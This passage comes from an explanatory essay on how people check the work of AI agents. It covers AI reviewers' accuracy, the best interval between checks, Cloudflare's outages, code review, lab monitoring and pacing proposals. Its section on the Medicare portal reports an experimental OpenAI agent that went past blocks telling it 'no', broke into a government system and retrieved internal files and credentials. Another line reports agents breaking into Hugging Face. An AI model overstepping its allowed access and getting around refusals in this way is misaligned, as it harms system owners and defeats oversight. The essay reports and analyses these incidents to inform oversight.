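| Reporting a flattering measure instead of the relevant one | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Trying several methods and reporting only the best results | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |

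The reviewer did little better than chance when it saw only the paper, and for flattering measures it flagged sound work slightly more often than flawed work. Logs and code helped a lot because they contain evidence that the paper leaves out. If an AI system tries ten methods and reports the best one, the other nine may appear only in the logs.

The false alarms still leave people with many papers to check. Suppose 10 papers in 100 report a flattering measure. Given logs and code, the reviewer would flag about 8 of those 10 and 26 of the 90 sound papers, so people would examine 34 papers to find 8 errors. That is better than reading all 100, and stronger models released since 2025 may raise fewer false alarms.

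The test was also easier than looking for an unknown input error, because the reviewer had a description of the research task and rules for detecting each flaw. People can't write such rules for assumptions they haven't thought to question.

Newer models can catch a wrong input when someone tells them where to look. Bastounis and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra that they were worried about one lemma in the Navier-Stokes paper and asked it to look for discrepancies. In less than three and a half minutes, it found that the paper and the Lean code required different numbers of derivatives, and identified the lines responsible. It found the mismatch even though it came from the company that had published the proof. But the researchers had already picked out the lemma, which may have been the harder part.

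AI reviewers can also reject work too readily. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026) retells how the mathematician Melissa Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of OpenAI's prominent results. The reply was that the result was a serious hallucination and that nobody should cite it without a full expert audit. Lee's test doesn't show whether the result or the objection was wrong, and a team that received many such warnings would need experts to judge which were right.

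### Do AI reviewers share the author's blind spots?

There is little direct evidence on this question, but the physics test by Chandra and colleagues shows that models from different companies can make the same mistake. One problem required equations for four dimensions, but Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and the Chinese model GLM 5.3 both used five-dimensional formulas from the same published paper without adapting them. Without web access, those two models and DeepSeek's model all calculated lengths instead of areas.

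If one of these models had written the answer and another had reviewed it, the reviewer might well have agreed. The evidence for this is only indirect, because the models were solving the problem, not reviewing each other's work. GPT-6 Astra got the problem right with web access, so a stronger reviewer could probably have caught the mistake.

Shared blind spots limit what a team can gain by adding reviewers. Suppose a piece of work contains 100 errors, and 30 of them come from a misunderstanding that all the available models share. A reviewer that catches 90% of the other errors will find 63. A second one might find 6 of the remaining 7, but ten more reviewers would still miss the 30. Singh and Pawar's gates had a similar weakness. Three gates that used the same method caught little more than one did alone.

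A reviewer with different information may therefore help more than another model with the same documents.

### When the model is right and the reference is wrong

Some recent evidence is more encouraging, because models have helped people find errors in material that experts had supplied as correct. Chandra and colleagues collected 50 unpublished physics problems and their solutions from specialists. A world expert would typically need about a day or less to solve one. GPT-6 Astra, with web access, solved 49 of them for an average of less than $3 each.

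Astra's score was lower at first because several of its answers didn't match the experts' solutions. When the researchers went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in those solutions. After the experts corrected the errors, Astra's answer was right in each of these cases.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports the same problem on a larger scale. Experts examined 98 apparent failures on 202 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. They traced 86 to errors in the benchmark, 4 to the grading and 8 to the models. They also found errors in the question or reference solution for 30 of the 50 problems in a condensed matter physics test.

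In the physics test, Astra worked out its own answers without seeing the experts' solutions, and people investigated when the two disagreed. Perkin-Elmer's staff, by contrast, had explained such a disagreement away.

At a few dollars per calculation, a company can afford to have a second agent recalculate many of its important figures. But to catch a wrong input, the second agent has to start from different information. If Renfe had given an agent its incorrect size limits and asked it to design a train, the design would have had the same error. An agent that had to work out the limits from the infrastructure records might have exposed it.

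Comparing answers also misses an error when the model makes the same mistake as the person who wrote the reference solution. The grader marks the answer as correct, so nobody has a reason to look again.

Models can also reject or replace correct inputs. Without web access, Astra rejected two of the physics problems as impossible, although both had solutions. On another problem, Claude Opus 5.5 found a relevant paper and used its starting data instead of the data in the question. An engineer who had deliberately changed a value could get back a correct calculation for the old one. When an agent finds a conflict between its instructions and a source, it is safer to report both values and ask which one the person meant.

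## How often should people check, and at which stage?

Checking takes time, but so does redoing work after an unnoticed error. Computer scientists have studied this trade-off because a supercomputer can have several failures a day. Long calculations therefore stop regularly to save a copy of their progress and restart from the latest copy after a crash.

A crash is obvious, but after a silent error, such as a changed digit in the computer's memory, the calculation carries on with a wrong number, and the next saved copy may contain it too. In *Assessing general-purpose algorithms to cope with fail-stop and silent errors*, Benoit, Cavelan and colleagues (2014) checked the results before saving each copy and worked out how long to wait between checks. The same reasoning applies to a chain of agents, which will keep building on a mistake until it is found.

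### The best interval

Suppose agents fill in records at *s* units an hour and make *e* errors per unit. After every *W* units, the chain stops for a check that takes *V* hours. If the check finds an error, the agents redo all *W* units.

Each check adds *V*/*W* hours per unit. The chance that a segment contains an error is about *eW*, and redoing the segment takes *W*/*s* hours, which adds *eW*/*s* hours per unit on average. So:

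added time per unit ≈ *V*/*W* + *eW*/*s*

Frequent checks make the first term large, and infrequent checks make the second one large. The total is smallest when the two are equal:

*W* = √(*Vs*/*e*)

*A survey on checkpointing strategies* (Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues, 2024) gives the same rule in hours. The best interval is √(μ(*V* + *C*)), where μ is the average time between errors and *C* is the time it takes to save a copy. Here saving takes no extra time, so *C* is zero, and μ is 1/(*es*). The older rule for crashes, the Young/Daly formula, is √(2μ*C*). The 2 appears because a crash interrupts the work at once and so wastes half a segment on average, whereas a silent error wastes the whole segment.

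The table uses a one-hour check and one error per 100,000 units.

| | 10 units an hour | 1,000 units an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Best interval | 1,000 units | 10,000 units |
| Working time between checks | 100 hours | 10 hours |
| Chance that a segment fails | 1% | 10% |
| Added time | 2% | 20% |
| Sound units per hour | 9.8 | 833 |

The hundredfold speed-up falls to about 85-fold. The fast chain should stop ten times as often per hour as the slow chain, but do ten times as much work between stops. It can leave more work unchecked because redoing 10,000 units would take it only 10 hours, compared with 1,000 hours for the slow chain.

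If the check also becomes a hundred times faster, taking 36 seconds, the best interval returns to 1,000 units and the added time to 2%. A team can also combine quick and slow checks. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for saved copies, with low-overhead copies made at short intervals for common failures and high-overhead copies at long intervals for rare ones. In the fast chain, a team could run a 36-second test for ordinary slips every 1,000 units and an hour-long expert review for errors a hundred times rarer every 100,000 units. Together, these checks would bring the added time to about 4%.

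Nobody knows the true error rate in advance, but the interval between checks doesn't have to be exact. An interval twice or half as long as the best one increases the added time by only a quarter, from 20% to 25% in the fast chain.

The approximation works only while *eW* is small. At 100,000 units an hour, the formula gives an interval of 100,000 units, which would contain one error on average, so nearly two-thirds of segments would fail. A more exact calculation shows that with this check and error rate, no chain can deliver more than about 37,000 sound units an hour, however fast it runs.

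When errors are frequent or checks are slow, supercomputer operators can run the same calculation three times in parallel and accept a result if at least two runs agree. This is less reliable for agents built on the same model, since they may all misread a request in the same way.

### When the harm lasts

So far, we have assumed that an error only adds the time it takes to redo the segment. That assumption is reasonable for a draft nobody has used, but not for payments or emails that have already gone out.

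Suppose each unit in a failed segment does lasting harm worth *D* hours of work, and this harm is the main cost. Then:

added cost per unit ≈ *V*/*W* + *eWD*

*W* = √(*V*/(*eD*))

The best interval no longer depends on speed. If *D* is 0.1, or six minutes of work, people should check both chains every 1,000 units. The slow chain still works for 100 hours between checks, but the fast one works for an hour and then waits an hour for the check. The fast chain therefore delivers about 500 units an hour, and the speed-up falls from 100-fold to about 50-fold.

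Checking less often can add more expected harm than it saves in checking time, though a manager who sees the agents idle half the time will want to do it. Over 10,000 units, checking every 1,000 takes 10 hours, and the expected harm is equivalent to another 10 hours. A single check at the end takes one hour, but the expected harm rises to the equivalent of 100 hours.

These figures are approximate. Counting the time to redo the work as well would shorten the slow chain's interval to about 700 units and barely change the fast chain's. If harm comes only from the units after the error, the interval would be about 1,400 units for both chains.

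The fast chain could also keep working during the check, but if the check fails, another 1,000 units are exposed. The chance of failure is 1%, so the expected harm is about equal to the benefit of the extra hour of work. The slow chain would expose only 10 more units, so there is no good reason to stop it during the check.

Keeping the harm reversible is often the better solution. An agent can prepare 10,000 payments and send none of them until the check is over. A mistake then takes only time to fix, so the longer interval between checks is safe again, though some payments will go out hours later. *Measuring the Impact of a Delay Buffer on Quality Costs* studies a similar method in factories, where a "delay buffer" holds back the output of an unreliable machine while inspectors test some of it.

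Both formulas also assume that a check takes the same time however much work it covers, as a fixed set of tests might. If a reviewer must read everything, at *k* hours a unit, output can't exceed 1/*k* units an hour. At 36 seconds a unit, the limit is 100 units an hour, even if the agents could produce 1,000. Checking less often doesn't raise the limit, because the total reading stays the same. The reviewer may as well read in small portions and find the errors sooner.

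### When errors are not evenly spread

The formulas assume that errors are equally likely at any time. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues report that computer failures are often more frequent early on, in which case the intervals should start short and grow longer. Failures also come in bursts, and some systems switch to a shorter interval when one begins.

*Opportunities for Improved Statistical Process Control*, a study of factory inspection, recommends cancelling some inspections at the start of a production run if the run starts in good order, because a fault has had little time to develop. Similarly, a team repeating a task that went well yesterday can delay its first check. A team that has just changed its specification or its AI model should check early, because it can't assume that the work is starting in good order.

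When an error takes time to show, the team also needs an older version to return to. Suppose every error shows up within a day. If today's check finds nothing, yesterday's copy is sound, but today's may contain an error that hasn't shown yet. Benoit, Herault and colleagues therefore propose keeping the older copy until a later check confirms that the newer one is sound.

Saving copies more often does not make up for finding errors late. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) shows that the best interval between copies is roughly the same however long it takes to find errors, because a given delay adds the same loss per error no matter how many copies exist.

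### Where inspection pays

Manufacturers have long had to decide where in a production chain to inspect. *A review on optimisation of part quality inspection planning* (Rezaei-Malek, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2019) describes the task as choosing when, where and how much to inspect.

According to Trippi's *A Computer-Based Model for Inspection Planning* (1968), Lindsay and Bishop's influential *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort* (1964) found that total cost is lowest when a factory inspects either every item or none at each possible inspection point. Suppose inspecting an item takes 3 minutes and a missed defect adds 300 minutes of work later. If 2% of items are defective, each 3-minute inspection saves an average of 6 minutes of later work. This is true for every item, so the factory should inspect them all. If only 0.5% are defective, each inspection saves an average of 1.5 minutes,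 less than it takes, so the factory should inspect none.

This holds when the costs simply add together and checking one item reveals little about the next. It doesn't hold for items made from the same wrong drawing, because they all share the defect. A reviewer who reads ten records out of 10,000 will miss most isolated slips but may well notice a mistake that appears in all of them. Sampling is therefore better suited to input errors than to rare execution errors, provided the reviewer knows what the records should contain.

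According to Trippi, where to inspect depends partly on how much the later stages would spend on an item that is already defective, and on whether the defect will still be accessible. A fault inside an assembly, for example, may be easy to test for until the outer casing goes on. Similarly, in Singh and Pawar's financial reports, a wrong figure was easiest to recognise before the agents turned it into ratios and prose.

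The exact position of inspections may not matter much, since placing them slightly wrong had relatively little effect on total cost in Trippi's computer experiments. But Trippi assumed that inspectors never miss a defect. *Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process* allows for missed defects, and finds that the best policy then doesn't always follow a simple pattern.

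An inspection also has to produce its result in time. In *The Impact of Inspection Delay on Process and Inspection Lot Sizing*, Porteus (1990) measures the delay by the number of units the factory makes before it learns the result. This number is *v* × *d* from the first section. If the delay is large, the factory should inspect only once.

The fast chain finishes a run of 10,000 units in 10 hours, so an inspection that takes a day to return a result is too late to stop it. Porteus also considers the value of automatic inspection that examines every unit and halts production at the first defect. This removes the delay for any defect the inspection can recognise.

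### Checking the inputs first

Redoing a segment corrects an execution error, but if the specification is wrong, the agents will produce the same wrong result again. A specification error is also present from the first unit, so there is no reason to delay checking for it.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the specification for a run of 10,000 units is wrong. Unless someone checks earlier, the work is checked only at the end, when each faulty unit has already done lasting harm worth 0.1 hours. Reading the specification takes an hour and catches half of these errors. Checking a trial batch of 100 units also takes an hour but catches 80%, because some mistakes are easier to see in the results than in the specification.

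| Checks before the full run | Units exposed, on average | Harm and early checking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 hours |
| Read the specification | 500 | 51 hours |
| Check a trial batch | 208 | 22 hours |
| Both | 104 | 12 hours |

The last row assumes that the trial batch also catches 80% of the errors that the reader missed. If the same person does both checks with the same misunderstanding, the real benefit will be smaller.

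The harm doesn't depend on how fast the run is, but if the work is fully reversible, speed weakens the case for checking first. The slow chain loses 1,000 hours when a run is wasted, so even a 10% risk justifies 100 hours of checking. The fast chain loses 10 hours, so the same risk justifies only one hour. In METR's game, building first made sense because nobody outside the team relied on the prototypes.

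People should focus their early checks on the inputs to irreversible steps. They can correct a wrong figure in an internal draft at the next review, but they should compare a figure with an independent source before agents use it to send 10,000 invoices.

### A faulty file that went everywhere

A team can also apply the idea of a trial batch to the finished product through staged release, which means giving a change to a small share of users, watching what happens and then extending it to more. Cloudflare, whose network carries and protects traffic for many websites, published a detailed account of what happened when it skipped this step.

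Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether a visitor is a person or a bot. The model needs a file listing the traits it uses to make that estimate. A database query generated a new version of the file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent each one to its entire network so that the model could keep up with attackers.

On 18 November 2025, according to Cloudflare (2025), engineers changed a database's permissions to make it more secure. A query used to generate a file of traits for a model then returned duplicate entries from a second set of tables. The query didn't specify which set to use, because the people who wrote it had assumed it would have access to only one. The model normally used about 60 traits, but the new file had more than 200, which exceeded the limit of the software on Cloudflare's servers. The software crashed when it read the file, and people trying to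 visit customers' sites saw error pages.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change the permissions |
| 11:28 | Customers' traffic begins to fail |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 13:05 | Engineers reduce the impact by bypassing part of the system |
| 13:37 | They are confident that the file is the cause |
| 14:24 | They stop new files from spreading |
| 14:30 | An earlier file is in place and most traffic flows again |
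| 17:06 | All services are back to normal |

Cloudflare detected the failure within three minutes but needed another two hours to find the cause. As with Robodebt, most of the damage came after detection. An instant alarm would have saved only three of the 182 minutes before most traffic recovered.

The diagnosis took a long time partly because the network kept recovering. Engineers were updating the database cluster gradually, so the query produced a good file when it ran on an old part and a bad one when it ran on an updated part. The whole network could fail, recover and fail again as new files arrived. Cloudflare's staff thought this looked more like an attack than an internal fault. Their suspicion grew when the company's status page, which ran on separate infrastructure, also went down by coincidence.

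Cloudflare introduced the database change in stages, but this didn't protect customers because any updated part of the database could produce a file for the entire network. The gradual change also made the fault harder to diagnose. Staging can limit the damage only if it covers everything the change produces.

### What Cloudflare changed

Cloudflare already released new software in stages, first to employees, then to free users, then to a growing share of everyone else. The system could automatically withdraw a version if something looked wrong. But changes to settings and data files, known as configuration, reached most servers within seconds. In its *Code Orange* plan (2025), Cloudflare acknowledged that this speed was often useful but rarely necessary.

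The same weakness had caused a second outage on 5 December, when Cloudflare rushed out a change to protect customers from a newly found vulnerability. The outage affected 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. Delaying the change would also have been risky, because attackers could have used the vulnerability in the meantime.

According to the spring 2026 update on Cloudflare's *Code Orange*, most internal configuration changes now go out gradually too. A new system monitors each step and reverses the change if the network's health declines. If a server can't read a new file, it keeps using the old one or, if there isn't one, lets traffic through with reduced bot detection. Cloudflare's own prediction is that a repeat of the November fault would reach only a small percentage of traffic, which is plausible for a fault that crashes servers within minutes.

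The rules from Cloudflare's *Code Orange* also require a service to verify that its dependencies are in the expected state before it processes anything. In November, counting the file's entries would have been enough to reject it.

Releases can be both staged and frequent. Cloudflare started more than 50 deployments in one week for its system that runs customers' programs, often with several moving through the stages at once. The least critical groups get updates sooner and more often, and the most critical ones get them more slowly.

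### Stopping halfway

Another outage shows how much a gradual change can limit damage, even when nobody planned it as a safeguard. In February 2026, while the improvements were under way, Cloudflare introduced an automated task to remove blocks of internet addresses that customers no longer wanted. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, explain that a bug made the task request every customer-owned block instead of only those awaiting deletion, and the task then began removing them all.

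The task withdrew the blocks one after another, and an engineer stopped it after 50 minutes, when it had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306, or 25%. At that pace, it would have needed more than three hours to withdraw them all, so people had time to step in. If it had withdrawn every block at once, an engineer who reacted just as quickly would have saved none.

Recovery took longer for blocks whose settings the task had deleted. Where the task had only withdrawn blocks, many customers could restore them from Cloudflare's website, and about 800 blocks were back within two and a half hours of the outage's start. The task had also deleted the settings of about 300 other blocks, and engineers did not finish rebuilding those settings until 23:03, more than five hours after the outage began.

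Cloudflare had reviewed and tested the new code, but the tests followed the steps a customer would take and didn't cover what the task would do on its own. The company now plans a circuit breaker, which will halt changes that happen too fast or affect too much. This could also suit AI agents, because it works without checking whether an instruction is right. If an agent that normally deletes five records a day starts deleting 500, the breaker can stop it until a person reviews the deletions.

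### What a small release can reveal

Staged release works only if the fault appears before the next stage begins. In this example, a company releases a change to 1% of its users for an hour, then to 10% for another hour, then to everyone. The last column compares the total exposure with that of an immediate release to all users.

| Time until someone notices the fault | Exposure, compared with immediate release |
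|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1% |
| 90 minutes | 4% |
| 24 hours | 92% |

The two cautious hours are almost no help against a fault that takes a day to notice. The company would have to hold the change at 1% for the whole day, however quickly its agents had written it. Rare faults may need longer still, because a small group of users takes more time to run into them.

The company must also track measures that would reveal the error. Cloudflare's servers returned error messages, which a program can count, but the online shop's wrong €15 limit would produce none. Sales in the first group might even rise, which could persuade the manager to extend the offer sooner unless someone was also watching delivery costs.

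## What do AI laboratories and regulators now require people to check?

Anthropic's engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. People can't read eight times as much code with the same care, so AI companies have to decide which actions in their own work need a person's approval, which to leave to automatic monitors, and which a person should review only afterwards.

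Anthropic's Claude Code now uses an automatic check by default instead of permission requests, which had led to approval fatigue. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026, set out plans to secure the company's research environments and expand its monitoring of models' "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes out as it works. A month earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

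These arrangements differ in how much an agent can do before an error comes to light:

| Arrangement | Earliest an error can come to light | Work exposed by then |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each action | When the person answers | None, if the person notices the error |
| A program approves each action | Within seconds | None, if the program recognises the error |
| A monitor reads the agent's reasoning and raises an alarm | Within seconds, plus the time until someone reads the alarm | Whatever the agent does in the meantime |
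| People examine the records later | After days, weeks or months | Everything that relied on the error since |

Anthropic and OpenAI have also agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic accepted an assessment by METR in October. These evaluators are unlikely to catch a single bad command, but they can check whether the monitors work and whether anyone reads the alarms. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given evaluators the full "employee-like access" they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

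### Should a person have to read the code?

Software organisations disagree sharply about whether people should review code, and Newman and colleagues describe both extremes. StrongDM, a software company, instructs its agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans". OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, and Debian, the volunteer project behind a version of Linux, require human review of every change, for security and so that a person is responsible.

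The best argument for StrongDM's rule is that hurried reviews add delay and find few problems. One developer told Newman and colleagues that people in a rush want an approval, not a review. In their survey, 42% felt pressure to review faster more often than before AI-assisted coding, 13% felt it less often, and 56% found reviewing more draining. Compulsory review can also make authors careless. Another developer described colleagues who pass on whatever the agent wrote and expect reviewers to catch the problems. A company without reviewers has a strong reason to build good tests, and its staff can spend their time checking what the program does instead of how the code looks.

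Supporters of human review can answer that tests mostly catch the errors somebody thought to test for. A reviewer who knows the business may also see that the request itself was wrong. People who read the code also know how the product works, which matters when it fails. One developer hesitated to hand reviews over entirely to an agent because reading changes was the main way of keeping up with the product. Cloudflare's November outage would probably have taken even longer to diagnose if the engineers had never read the code involved. It's less clear how much ordinary reviews still help people understand the code. In the survey, 43% thought reviews had become less useful for this, and 38% disagreed.

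A rule that requires approval doesn't guarantee the approver time to review. Suppose a team submits 300 changes a day and has five reviewers, each with two hours a day for reviews. If every change needs approval, the reviewers can spend an average of two minutes on each. If only the riskiest tenth need it, they can spend 20 minutes on each of those, but automatic tests have to catch the errors in the rest.

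Someone then has to decide which changes are risky. Reviewers used to look less closely at code from colleagues with a good record, but one developer said this no longer works because nobody can tell how much of the code the author has thought about. Sorting changes by what they could damage, such as payments or customer data, avoids that problem.

The developers in the study favoured more organisational support for reviewing and having authors and tools do some of the work before a change reaches a reviewer. Newman and colleagues recommend that companies require authors to get an AI review before they submit anything. This would leave reviewers with fewer small mistakes to catch, but it wouldn't correct an author's misunderstanding of the request.

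Neither extreme seems right for all software. StrongDM's rule is easier to defend for a program that the company can test thoroughly and restore within minutes than for one that sends out money, where a wrong €15 limit could pass every test. The rule at Debian and OWASP does more good if someone also limits how many changes each reviewer has to approve.

### The breach of the Medicare portal

In September 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website in June. Jose and Thomas (2026) report in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* that he was deeply disappointed by how long OpenAI took to tell the government. OpenAI seems to have taken even longer to find the breach than to report it.

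The agent was an experimental model that did not have all the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which reproduces much of the company's statement, reports that one of the model's training tasks was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. OpenAI expected the model to use published statistics. Instead, the model found a way into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, where it ran commands and retrieved internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed anyone's medical records.

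The task was harmless, so a person asked to approve it in advance would have had no reason to object. The agent went wrong while carrying it out. Albanese said the agent had met blocks telling it "no" and found a way around them. A program that paused an agent whenever it tried to get past a refusal might have stopped this one within seconds.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages released to parliament:

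| Stage | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August | up to 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to the agency | 12 August to 10 September | at least 29 days |
| From the email to someone at the agency reading it | 10 to 11 September | almost 36 hours |
| From reading it to confirming the weakness in the portal | 11 to 15 September | 4 days |

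OpenAI had sent the email to an address for security tips from the public, which agency staff checked once a day. The news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office.

The breach might have gone undetected for much longer. OpenAI found it only because the Hugging Face incident had prompted the company to look back through billions of training and evaluation runs. The Australian government's own systems hadn't detected anything.

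Nobody was building on what the agent had done, so exposed work is a poor measure of the damage here. The danger was that the portal had a weakness its owners didn't know about, and for 83 days anyone else who found it could have used it.

The first warning was also inaccurate. OpenAI said in its email that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials (such as passwords or access keys), but in its statement at the end of September it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. An agency that relied on the email might have given the case too low a priority, though nothing in the timeline shows that this happened. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, said the company had learned that it is better to inform people "even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian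 inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). That is probably right, provided the sender marks what is still uncertain and corrects any errors later.

A government review then made 18 recommendations, and the government accepted them all. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes one, to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". If the law had required OpenAI to report the breach within three days of finding it, the agency would have heard after 57 days instead of 83. The first 54 of those days passed before OpenAI found the breach, so only earlier detection would have shortened them. Kwon said OpenAI would monitor models more closely during training.

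A reporting duty also needs a clear definition of what to report. In a related case, OpenAI's agents found an exposed access key and used it to query a Victorian health agency's reporting system. OpenAI said it was unclear how much of the system's information should have been accessible. If companies report every doubtful case, the people who read the reports could face a backlog, as code reviewers do.

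Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Australia also plans a dedicated AI regulator and "significant penalties". Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told Jose and Thomas that governments should first consider enforcing existing laws against breaking into computers.

### What European law asks of overseers

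The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants or help decide who receives public benefits. Under Article 14, makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, ignore or reverse that output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias.

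These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts and toys.

Article 14 sets no limit on speed or workload. It requires oversight to suit the risks, the context and the system's level of autonomy, so a court could decide that an overseer with too little time isn't effective. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to give overseers the necessary training, authority and support, which could include time. But no numerical limit in the Act prevents a recruiter from having to confirm an AI system's verdicts on 400 applicants in an eight-hour day, which leaves 72 seconds for each.

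The Act is more specific about systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it.

Most coding agents fall outside the Act's high-risk category, which depends mainly on what a system is used for. Even Robodebt might have fallen outside it. The Act covers AI systems that public authorities use to reclaim benefits, but Robodebt used simple averaging under a rule written by officials, which probably doesn't count as AI.

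### Slowing the chain itself

If people can't check faster, another option is to slow the work down. In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress deliberately (Fortune, 2026). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thezvi puts the number of signatures at 1,224 and points out that the letter asked the government to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one.

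Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in two essays. In September, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a possible law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He still opposes a general pause.

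The limit on self-improvement would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a new frontier model to make future frontier models more capable. Errors could spread very far when one model helps build the next. If a new model writes the training code for its successor, or judges the successor's training data, any hidden flaw in the new model becomes an input error for the successor. The wait would give people time to look for such flaws before a successor depends on the model.

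The wait would also limit how often a new model could help build the next one. The table shows the number of model generations per year, assuming that all work on the next model has to wait.

| Time to build each model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 30 days | 12 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 7 days | 52 | 17 | 5.4 | 3.8 |

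At the slowest pace, even a 90-day wait removes less than one generation a year. But if AI cut the building time to a week, the same wait would reduce the number of generations from 52 a year to fewer than four. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during the wait.

WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought much of the speedup was due to help from AI.

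Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait of its own and may lengthen it. It also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times reports that the delay let the company move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That suggests people can make good use of extra time, though the figure doesn't show how many issues were serious or how many Anthropic would have fixed anyway.

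### Too short, too slow or self-serving?

Some critics think the wait is far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes for the sake of argument that once AI can improve itself, it would become dangerous after six more generations. Waiting 14 days each time would add only 84 days, while waiting 60 to 90 days would add about 12 to 18 months. Two weeks is also short compared with how long some problems take to surface. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the Medicare breach, although for most of that time it wasn't looking.

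Others think government checks would slow American companies too much. David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, objected in August to an earlier proposal for a body that would test and approve models before release. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him calling it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted that models would wait in line for tests and that China would win.

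Such a queue is a serious concern if the regulator has too few testers. But the concern applies more to compulsory approval than to a fixed wait, which ends on a set date however busy the testers are. Amodei's plan includes both. He wants compulsory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and would block models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety.

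Either kind of delay could let Chinese companies catch up. Amodei says that US companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Chinese companies didn't wait, two 90-day waits could use up a six-month lead, though the loss would be smaller if work continued with older models. Amodei believes that the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions and that the US can also slow China through export controls. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown after the September essay, and that Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook".

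Sacks also accuses the companies of regulatory capture, or shaping rules to serve the businesses those rules are supposed to control. An expensive system of tests and audits could keep smaller rivals out of the market. In a September post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he argued that Anthropic and OpenAI lead the field and can slow down whenever they like, without a new approval process or an exemption from antitrust law. He also questioned METR's independence, saying it was "intertwined" with Anthropic's investors and staff.

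The companies answer that a company that slows down alone may be overtaken. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, the game that Ford and Sterman used to explain why engineers hide problems. Anthropic's own wait fits both views. It shows that a company can act without a law, as Sacks says, but Anthropic chose to wait 14 days itself while recommending 60 to 90 days for everyone.

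The charge of regulatory capture is stronger against the plan's tests and audits than against its waiting period. Tests and audits have fixed costs, which are a heavier burden for a small company than for Anthropic. The waiting period would mainly bind companies with frontier models, giving their rivals time to catch up. Whatever Amodei's motives are, lawmakers could reduce the risk of capture by exempting small developers and having the government choose and pay the evaluators.

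OpenAI proposed a different design in November, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). Companies should show they have sufficient safeguards before their models pass each of a series of capability thresholds, and the first test would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. Unlike a waiting period, which ends whether or not anyone has found the flaws, this design would hold companies back until they passed the test. But its effectiveness depends on the quality of the test, and if the companies help to write it, the design is open to the same charge of capture.
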